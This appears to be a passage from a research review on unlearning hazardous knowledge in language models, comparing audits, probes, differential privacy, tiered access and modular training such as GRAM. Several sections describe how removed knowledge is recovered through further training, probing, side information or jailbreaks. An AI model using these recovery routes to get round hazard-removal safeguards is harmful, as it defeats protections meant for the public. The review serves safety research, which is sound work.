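Suppressing the hidden information reduced utility hardly more than NPO did. But on MUSE-News, both methods lowered the original model's score on retained facts by about a quarter. PARS also added two hours of training on each benchmark and needed 15% to 50% more memory.

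The paper's summary overstates the gains shown in its own table. It reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples, but the table gives a forgotten-facts score of 13.0 and a reduction of 12.6%. It also reports that PARS cut the recovery of forgotten wording by 61% relative to SAM, a method designed to resist further training, but the table implies 35%. The improvement is modest, and a user who samples 64 answers still gets most of what the original model would reveal. The team didn't test PARS on WMDP, so its effect on benign virology knowledge is unknown.

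### Splitting the information between two models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what remains in bits. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not. Let O be the original model's activations on that text and U the unlearned model's. *Partial information decomposition* splits what O and U together reveal about Y into four parts:

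I(Y;O,U) = I_O + I_U + I_∩ + I_syn

I(Y;O) = I_O + I_∩

I(Y;U) = I_U + I_∩

I_O is information that only the original model has, so it measures what unlearning removed. I_U is information that only the unlearned model has. I_∩ is information that either model reveals by itself, which Goel and colleagues define as residual knowledge. I_syn is information that requires both models. For example, if O and U are independent coin tosses and Y records whether they match, neither toss alone reveals anything about Y, but together they reveal the full bit.

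There are three equations for four unknown parts, so an auditor must define one part separately. Goel and colleagues estimate I_∩ with two simple classifiers. One predicts Y from O and the other predicts it from U, and training penalises them for disagreeing:

I_∩ = H(Y) − min ½[H_f(Y|O) + H_g(Y|U)], subject to f(O) = g(U)

H_f and H_g are the log-losses of the classifiers f and g. Making their predictions agree excludes information that only one model contains. Goel and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the shared information, but the bound holds only if the predictions agree exactly. If the penalty for disagreement is too weak, the estimate can be too high.

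The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, in bits.

| Method | Removed (I_O) | Residual (I_∩) | Sum, I(Y;O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the forget set | – | 0.002 | – |

The near-zero figure for the retrained model suggests that the estimator doesn't find residual knowledge where there is none. But the values in the last column should be the same for every unlearning method, because I(Y;O) depends only on the original model. They vary by 0.26 bits, more than the residual knowledge reported for SimNPO and RMU combined. The ranking may be right, but the individual figures are not accurate enough to certify a model.

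Residual knowledge predicted which models an attacker could restore. Across model sizes, datasets and methods, its correlation with the success of further training was between 0.60 and 0.71. For an attack that removes one direction from the activations, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.56. A standard test for memorised training data had correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. Even a correlation of 0.71 explains about half of the variation, so low residual knowledge doesn't guarantee that recovery will fail.

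The two studies' results for RMU conflict. It left the least residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues, but it leaked the most over 64 samples in the TOFU tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, with a score of 96.7. One likely reason is that the audit measures whether a text belonged to the forget set, not whether the model knows the facts in it. Forget-set membership works as the target Y for TOFU because the forgotten and retained authors are otherwise alike. It would not work for hazardous biology with Wikipedia as the retain set, since any competent model can distinguish virology from geography. An audit of hazardous knowledge would need to use the answers as Y.

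### Whether the probe learned the answers itself

High probe accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than information stored in the model. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in each hidden layer, a generative probe has about 131 million weights, easily enough to memorise the 80 or so news questions it trains on. Testing on other questions rules out memorisation, but the probe may still infer some answers from related training questions.

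Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe by also training it on a task with random answers. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained them again after assigning each word a random label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model under study. The gap between the two scores, called *selectivity*, is still a standard check, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the activations themselves may help with the random task. The check also works only if the same words recur in training and testing, because a probe cannot learn the random label of a word it never saw in training.

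Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that mutual information doesn't distinguish between reading an answer from a model's activations and learning the task. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. Someone who knows enough biology can work out the answer to a WMDP question from the question alone, so by this measure even an untrained network contains the answer. A large I(S;R) in Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem therefore does not show that a model has learned anything. The relevant quantity is how much more usable information the unlearned model contains than a model that never learned the subject.

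Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by asking whether the weights would differ if the fact were different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removed this fact completely, the weights would not depend on whether the true year was 1948 or 1949. This is perfect erasure, where A is the year and Z is the weights.

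Their test also has two controls. First, the facts don't help anyone guess one another, so training on some of them should not teach the rest. Second, on a set of invented birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On facts from the original training, unlearned models given this further training reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. The unlearned models must therefore have kept much of the knowledge they appeared to have lost.

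The generative probes had weaker controls. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared original and unlearned models but included no model that had never learned the facts. Several WMDP questions rely on the same information, so a probe may learn some test answers from its training questions, and Deeb and Roger had to filter the dataset for this reason. TOFU has a similar flaw. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on some TOFU questions, and it improved on the others. The probe scores may therefore overstate how much the models retained, though this alone wouldn't explain why probes recovered more from some unlearned models than from others.

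Comparing an unlearned model with retrained ones is a good control, but a difference between them does not always mean that the unlearned model has kept some of the knowledge. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured how closely the activations of unlearned image classifiers matched those of retrained ones on a forgotten class. Retrained models had an average similarity of 0.80 with one another. One unlearned model had a similarity of only 0.52 to the retrained models, even though it never identified the class correctly. Another scored 0.02, but this was because unlearning had damaged the model, cutting its accuracy on the retained classes to 28%.

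Most of this evidence concerns TOFU's invented authors or news articles that the models learned shortly before unlearning. Chew and colleagues argue that invented facts are easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, and Deeb and Roger's results support this. Two of Deeb and Roger's three methods kept recovery of the invented birthdays below 35%, compared with at least 88% for pretrained facts. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 97% of invented postcodes from a model's output probabilities after unlearning. They warn against applying results from such isolated facts to connected knowledge, or the reverse.

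### Different funnels for outputs and weights

The funnel inequality applies to whatever the user receives. The weights contain at least as much information about A as the outputs do, so a model has one position on the tradeoff curve when users receive only its outputs and another when they receive its weights.

Suppose a model's weights contain both yes-or-no answers, A and B, which agree 90% of the time, but its outputs follow the best scheme for revealing nothing about A. A customer learns 0.2 bits about B and nothing about A, while someone with the weights learns the full bit about A. The developer has given up 0.8 bits of utility for customers without gaining any protection against people who have the weights.

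*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) derives separate limits on how much information about forgotten data can be recovered from a model's weights and from its outputs. Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so the particular setting that training reached can reveal forgotten data even if no output does. The limit for weights grows with the number of weights, while the limit for outputs grows with the number of queries. In tests on image classifiers, the limit for outputs was orders of magnitude smaller at the same accuracy. The tradeoff between forgetting and error is therefore better when only outputs are accessible, provided the number of queries is limited.

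In principle, a developer could remove hazardous knowledge thoroughly from the weights without losing more utility than by hiding it. For example, the developer could replace the model with a table of every answer it is allowed to give, which would be as useful as the model and leak no more than the model's outputs do. The gap between the two curves therefore comes partly from current methods, which start with a model that already contains the hazardous knowledge and can reduce utility a great deal without removing it. In one test, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, yet further training still restored most of the forgotten facts.

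A result of "WMDP at chance, MMLU unchanged" therefore shows only that unlearning suppressed hazardous answers with little loss of utility. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, recommends stating whether a method for closed models is claimed to suppress answers, control access or remove information. The distinction matters for a safeguard that Goel and colleagues propose, which declines a query if classifiers on both the original and the unlearned model confidently link it to the forget set. With RMU on TOFU, this raised a standard score for forgetting from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered utility only from 0.51 to 0.49. But the provider must keep running the original model, so the forgotten knowledge is still on its servers.

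## Whether removed knowledge can be worked out from what remains

Even if an unlearning method erased every trace of a fact from a model's weights, the model might still infer it from other facts it had kept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. A model has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but it still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Together, these facts suggest that Mount Fuji is a volcano. They don't prove it, because meteorites also make craters, but strong evidence for a hazardous fact may be all an attacker needs.

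The developer could delete one of the two premises, but the model would then lose a harmless fact. Weakening the model's ability to reason would make it much worse at other tasks. Training the model to avoid this one inference would probably work only for some wordings of the prompt. This training also wouldn't stop a user from asking for the two premises separately and combining them.

In theory, a developer can hide a hazardous fact that follows from benign science without losing more bits of that science than the fact contains. A developer who can only delete whole facts may lose much more. If the hazardous fact has five derivations that share no premise, the developer must delete at least five benign facts, one from each derivation, to hide it.

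*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) uses the term *forget-closure* for everything that would have to be removed to delete a fact, including direct statements, paraphrases, intermediate results and every chain of reasoning that leads to the fact. To test whether models can make discoveries, Yang proposed deleting a known theorem and its forget-closure, then asking the model to prove the theorem again. A safety test could use the same procedure, but the developer would hope that the model fails.

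Barez and colleagues think the problem is worse for capabilities than for single facts, because a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has unlearned security exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. A model that has unlearned one way of making a dangerous chemical might find another way that is harder to detect. These are arguments rather than experimental results, and how much they matter depends on how often benign facts imply hazardous ones.

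### Dalenius's goal and side information

An early definition of privacy failed because of the same difficulty. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn more about a person than they could without it. He did not expect publishers to achieve this, and called eliminating such disclosures "not operationally feasible" (quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, 2017).

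Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet the goal against every reader, because a reader may have *side information*, meaning knowledge from elsewhere. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database reveals the average heights of women of different nationalities. Knowing that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman reveals little by itself, but a reader who also has the database can work out her exact height.

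The proof shows how to construct such a remark for almost any useful release. Suppose the release reveals a four-digit number, 5283, that was equally likely to be any other, and the secret is an unrelated four-digit number, 1907. The remark gives the last four digits of their sum, 7190. This alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who also has the release can subtract 5283 to recover it.

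Useful answers are rarely this random, so Dwork and Naor use a *randomness extractor*, a standard tool that produces nearly random digits from an unpredictable source. To hide a 10-bit secret with an error of one in 1,000, the answers must contain about 50 bits of min-entropy, a strict form of entropy that depends only on the probability of the most likely value. A variant of the extractor that corrects errors works when noise is added to the release. Limiting the reader's computing power doesn't protect the secret either, since the reader's part of the calculation is easy. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) concludes that hiding a secret and everything correlated with it would destroy all utility.

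For the user of a language model Z, the side information T is everything else the user can read, such as textbooks and search results. Together they reveal

I(A;Z,T) = I(A;T) + I(A;Z|T)

The last term is the information the model adds for someone who already has T. It can be positive even if I(A;Z) is zero, so perfect erasure does not guarantee protection against a user with side information.

The earlier example of two yes-or-no answers that agree 90% of the time illustrates this. In the best scheme with zero leakage, 80% of the time the message reveals only that the two answers are the same. In those cases, a user who looks up the benign answer in a textbook then knows the hazardous one for certain. The textbook alone gives 0.531 bits about the hazardous answer, and the textbook and message together give 0.8 bits on average, so the message adds 0.269 bits even though it leaks nothing by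 itself.

The theorem proves only that some harmful side information exists, not that real textbooks contain it, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". In their proof, someone who can see the secret writes the side information. A person who could do that for a weapons recipe could simply hand over the recipe. Experiments are needed to find out whether someone could work out the removed knowledge by combining ordinary books with what a model has kept. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) notes that a limit on disclosure may be possible for specific sets of side information, even though no limit holds for all sets. A developer could therefore try to set a limit on disclosure to a user with a particular library and search engine.

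### Bounding the added risk

In the height example, the reader learns Gross's height even if Gross isn't in the database, so leaving her out would not protect her. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, therefore proposed measuring how much a person's risk rises because they take part. A release method K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person and any set S of possible outputs,

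Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely, including a refusal by an insurer who reads the results. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups, and the data of 100 people can make an outcome up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. A guarantee for single training documents would weaken in the same way for a hazardous fact that appears in 100 of them.

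The closest equivalent standard for a language model is that it match a model trained without the hazardous documents. That model may still be dangerous if the hazardous knowledge can be worked out from benign science. The standard makes sense for a patient deciding whether to join a medical study, because the patient controls only their own data, but a developer also controls whether to release a model at all.

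For the developer, a better comparison is with a user who has textbooks and a search engine but no model. Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison in their laboratory trial. The corresponding quantity, I(A;Z|T), is zero if the textbooks already imply the answer, even if a novice would never work it out and the model can explain it in a minute. The added risk is therefore better measured by how much more often users succeed with the model, or by usable information, which takes the reader's abilities into account.

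### Facts that support a deleted fact

Wei, Niu and colleagues tested whether ordinary evaluations miss this problem. They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a database built largely from Wikipedia, and applied five unlearning methods under several training settings. They then asked each unlearned model about related facts and collected those it still affirmed, in chains of up to three links. Another model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well these surviving facts supported the deleted one.

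In most settings, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective when the evaluation counted the surviving facts, and in more than half, over 30% less effective. These percentages exaggerate the problem where unlearning had hardly worked. In one case, effectiveness fell from 2.7% to 0.7%, a 74% reduction. The table gives five settings in which unlearning had a larger effect. The first two columns of figures show the average fall in the judge's rating.

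| Model | Method | Deleted fact alone (%) | With related facts (%) | Other nearby answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SCRUB | 95.9 | 65.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient ascent | 79.6 | 62.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 69.0 | 58.5 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SCRUB | 96.3 | 94.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 38.9 | 24.4 | 94.3 |

SCRUB trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original on the data to be forgotten and match it elsewhere. It forgot the most but also changed many answers about unrelated facts nearby. The most encouraging result was NPO on Llama, where only 6% of the supporting facts survived and 94% of the other nearby answers stayed the same. This suggests that a method can sometimes remove much of what supports a fact without changing much else nearby, although the last column counts unchanged answers whether or not they were correct.

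The supporting evidence can be weak. In one example, a model no longer assigned high confidence to the claim that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto, after unlearning. Its answers still confirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two claims, but they make it only plausible.

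The judge also saw the deleted fact before rating the evidence for it. An attacker would have to find the answer among thousands of possibilities, which is harder than recognising that some facts support a given answer. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 examples, but the students had also seen the deleted facts. The study gives good evidence that testing only the deleted fact overstates forgetting, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could recover a fact without seeing it first.

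### How connections affect what survives

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether the links between facts predict which ones survive unlearning. Their framework, SKEB, measures entanglement in the subject matter using networks of names that the texts mention together. They built one network for the people, places and events in the Harry Potter books and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010. A prompt's score is the sum of the weights of the names in it. A central figure has a weight of 1, and the weight falls with distance, to 0.72 for a name two links away.

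Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered higher-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The unlearning method WHP, which trains a model to give generic continuations in place of the forgotten material, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. GA+KL, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retained text, made it negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models forgot the best-connected facts most. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

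To test for cause and effect, they rewrote prompts to name more entities without changing the question. Correct recall rose from 11% to 69% under WHP but fell from 13% to 4% under GA+KL. Replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill also gives the model a clue, so the gain under WHP may come from side information in the prompt. Another result conflicts with the explanation for GA+KL. Prompts that appealed to the user's authority had the highest average scores, yet they raised recall under GA+KL for all four models in both subjects.

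Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Its AUC on held-out prompts reached 0.834, so it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen failure 83.4% of the time. But the classifier also used the unlearning method, model size, subject and style of prompt, and a third of the answers came from models before unlearning. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well links between facts predict what survives. SKEB measures recall, and a model can recall a well-connected fact without inferring it.

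### Whether models draw the inference themselves

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that a language model can infer a fact from clues scattered across its training data and then state it. GPT-3.5 was trained on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". No document identified the places, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. The model could then often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its food, without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

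Deleting every mention of a hidden place's name would not have stopped the model from identifying it. But the model had about 5,000 training examples for each place, and distances from three known cities are normally enough to fix a location. Even in these favourable conditions, the models failed on some tasks with a more complex hidden structure. Clues about a weapon would usually be rarer, less exact and mixed with unrelated text.

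Supporters of removal can reasonably reply that long chains of inference often fail. If each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step chain is right only about 35% of the time. Some practical details also cannot be derived at all. General biology might narrow a choice to four equally plausible mutations, but finding the right one would take an experiment. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored near chance on one version of the WMDP biology test despite having been trained on a great deal of other biology.

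This reply becomes weaker as models improve. If each step is right 99% of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time, and a model that can check its work may do better. The filtered models were small and had no training in extended reasoning, so their failures are weak evidence of what a leading model could infer from the same text.

### A test with deleted algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, directly tested whether models can work out knowledge they have unlearned. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forget 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, one at a time. They then gave each model a programming problem that required an algorithm as fast as the forgotten one. The model could run code, test its solution and get feedback on failed attempts. It had 128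 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels.

| Model after unlearning | Algorithms recovered without hints | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 12 easiest algorithms and none of the other eight. Hints act as side information, and even a general hint helped models recover algorithms they could not recover alone. Success with step-by-step hints is weaker evidence that a model can infer removed knowledge, because those hints contain most of what the developer removed.

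Reasoning seems to help models recover removed algorithms. The two Qwen models are the same size, but the Thinking version, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, recovered four more algorithms without hints. It was also better at programming before unlearning, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Some apparent rediscoveries may be memories that unlearning failed to erase. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Gemma still revealed knowledge of it in about a quarter of the checks, and it solved the Dijkstra problem in 88% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as approximate upper limits on reinvention. But unlearning may have caused some failures by damaging the model. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 53% after it unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, one of the algorithms it never recovered without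 hints. An intact model that never learned an algorithm might therefore reinvent it more often than these limits suggest.

### Stronger reasoning in 2026

The models in this test are small, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to larger ones. They did include models with 27 and 31 billion parameters in a milder test, which blocked an algorithm's name from the output but left the weights unchanged. Across four models, the block lowered the average success rate by 23 percentage points, but the share of algorithms that a model could solve at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%.

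Research published after a model's training cutoff offers another test, because the model has normally never seen it, as if a perfect filter had removed it. *InquiTree* (2026) compared AI agents on research problems from papers published before and after the cutoff, and found that they did worse on the later ones. This evidence is indirect, since the later problems may have been harder in other ways. At least one of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

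There is also evidence that language models can help find results that are absent from their training data. Zhao and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems built on language models that found algorithms better than the best known human designs on selected tasks, so no training document could have stated those algorithms. Both systems worked on problems where a computer can score each candidate, which let them try many and keep the best.

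A model can probably rebuild deleted knowledge more easily if it can test its guesses quickly and with little effort. An agent can run a suspected software exploit on a test machine in seconds and try again if it fails. Checking a guess about a virus usually takes laboratory work, so deleting experimental details in biology may protect for longer than deleting known exploits in cybersecurity.

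## Whether every user must get the same model

The funnel inequality limits what a release can contain when benign users and attackers both receive it. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can give different people different versions.

### One release or two

Encryption protects a message because the intended receiver has something the eavesdropper lacks. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a random bit, M, and shares a second random bit, the key K, with the receiver. The sender transmits M unchanged if K is 0 and flips it if K is 1. The eavesdropper sees only the transmitted bit C and learns nothing about M, so I(M;C) = 0. The receiver also has K and can recover M, so I(M;C,K) = 1. The honest reader in the funnel has no such key.

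Permission to use a fuller version of the model can serve as the key. In the earlier example of two answers that agree 90% of the time, the best release with zero leakage loses 0.8 bits about the benign answer B. Suppose the developer gives this release to the public and a version that answers both questions to vetted users. The inequality still applies to the public version, but vetted users lose nothing. The average loss per benign user is then

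n × (1 − v) × 0.8 bits

where n is the share of benign users who need the answer to B, and v is the share of those who get the full version. If 2% need it and the developer vets 90% of them, the average loss is 0.0016 bits, compared with 0.016 if everyone gets the public version. The saving shrinks if vetting is slow or turns away students and small laboratories.

Leakage now depends on how well the developer keeps attackers out of the full version. Suppose each of 50 attackers has an independent 5% chance of gaining access. The average leakage is only 0.05 bits per attacker, but there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can tell the others.

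### Different safeguards on the same weights

Some companies already give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar scheme for its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Permissions can also differ by subject. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, the trade publication VKTR reported that the company planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for some biomedical researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones.

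The public version of Fable 5 was initially less useful to benign users because it handed almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules its classifiers use to flag risky requests, which cut these handovers by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers questions about symptoms and laboratory results far more often, while dual-use work in virology and toxicology remains blocked. Much of the original loss of usefulness therefore seems to have come from imprecise classifiers rather than from any overlap between everyday biology and weapons.

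These safeguards limit outputs and leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights, where a successful jailbreak can reach it. Training a separately filtered model for each group of users would avoid this, but each version would need its own training run. Two newer methods are meant to produce several versions from one run.

### Reserving weights for hazardous knowledge

Selective gradient masking trains hazardous knowledge into a reserved part of the model that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops the method from gradient routing, an earlier technique that controls which parts of a network each piece of training data updates.

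Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token and calculates its loss. In the backward pass, it calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the loss. The training program then uses the gradients to update the weights. Masking changes one of the two passes, depending on the label of the text:

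| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Uses all weights | Sets gradients of general weights to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled benign | Sets reserved weights to zero | Normal | General only |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Normal | Both |

The procedure in the first row keeps labelled hazardous text from changing the general weights. The procedure in the second row trains the general weights to work without the reserved weights, so the model still functions after the developer sets those to zero.

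Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so a filter would have missed them. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the masked model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had reached the general weights. That share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But masking slowed the learning of English, and with perfect labels it removed no more Spanish than filtering did.

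The second test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter deleted articles classified as biology, and a strict one also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Wybitul and colleagues later adapted this set-up to vary how much a model's representations overlap. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to predict each subject equally well, so a higher figure means more knowledge was lost.

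| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained on more articles about other subjects in place of the deleted ones. Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking gives a better tradeoff than filtering, because at any given loss on the retained subjects, the masked model predicted biology worse. In the finished models, however, masking reduced the remaining biology knowledge from the equivalent of 5% of the normal computing power under the weak filter to 1%, but raised the penalty on neighbouring sciences from 7% to 38%. A developer who mainly wants to protect medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

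Removal by masking was about as hard to reverse as filtering. The masked model needed further training on 92 million biology tokens to match the ordinary model's performance, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 92 million for the strictly filtered one. After RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, the model needed only 13 million.

The full version, which keeps the reserved weights, learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85%, because biology text could update so few weights. When the team reserved more weights and let biology text update some shared ones, the penalty fell to 30%. Deleting the reserved weights then raised it to only 88%, compared with 95% with filtering. So vetted users also lose some capability, and improving their version leaves more hazardous knowledge in the public one.

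### Why unlabelled hazardous text collects in the reserved weights

Filtering does nothing about hazardous text that its classifier misses, but masking can still confine much of what the model learns from that text to the reserved weights. Labelled examples first train these weights to predict, say, virology, so the reserved part is already strongly active when the model later processes an unlabelled virology paper. A weight's gradient is the error signal reaching it multiplied by the activation it acts on, so if the error signals are equal, the reserved weights get larger gradients. They learn more from the paper and respond more strongly to the next one. They also predict part of the text, which leaves less error for the general weights to correct.

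Researchers call this effect *absorption*. To check for it, Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in the bilingual model with masking off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved part, and English text produced larger ones in the general part. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they learned. The team suspects that gradient direction also matters, but leaves this for future work.

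Absorption should work best when the unlabelled text resembles the labelled text, as it probably does when researchers remove labels from a uniform set of stories. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a forum post in slang, which may not activate the reserved weights. The Wikipedia test is more realistic in this respect, since many articles outside the biology category contain some biology.

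### One removable module for each domain

Selective gradient masking produces a full version of a model and a restricted one. A developer may want to grant access to each domain separately, since a biosecurity laboratory, for example, may need virology but not software exploits. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduced GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which makes this possible. The research company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

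Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core block and adds a small module for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the module for domain i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label of the text determines which modules are on:

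1. On text from a sensitive domain, the core and that domain's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a set probability.
2. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so that the core works well with modules on or off.

After training, the developer switches on the modules that a user may access. Four modules give 16 possible versions.

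Raising the probability that the core learns from sensitive text improves performance on retained topics but also on removed ones, a tradeoff like the one in selective gradient masking. Roland and colleagues measure performance by a *compute ratio*, which is 1 if a model predicts as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 if it predicts as well as that model did halfway through training. In a test on children's stories, raising the probability from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen on sensitive text, but in the main test they still learned from about half of it.

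### GRAM compared with other methods

The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code each contributed about 40 million tokens. Lisp, a rarely used programming language, stood in for a specialised codebase. The general papers went through the same text processing as the sensitive ones, so differences in the results should reflect subject knowledge rather than the format of scientific papers.

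Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four alternatives:

- Filtering trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four that each added one sensitive domain.
- LoRA, a method that adds a small set of weights to a frozen model, taught each sensitive domain to a model trained only on general text.
- Full fine-tuning did the same but adjusted all the weights in a separate copy of the model for each domain.
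- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text from the removed domains.

GRAM and LoRA nearly matched the results of filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains, but filtering needed five times as much training. Full fine-tuning performed similarly to GRAM, but the developer would have to run a separate model for each version. MaxEnt clearly failed, because further training on about half a million tokens per domain reversed most of its effect.

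The compute ratios from the smaller test on children's stories show the same weakness in MaxEnt. The models in that test had 26 million parameters, and the researchers removed story topics.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
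| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA scored low on removed topics partly because its model was worse at stories in general. The filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because knowing ordinary language is enough to predict most of a children's story.

On the realistic data, GRAM's modules worked better in combination than LoRA adapters did. With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on together. Combining four LoRA adapters made performance worse in every domain.

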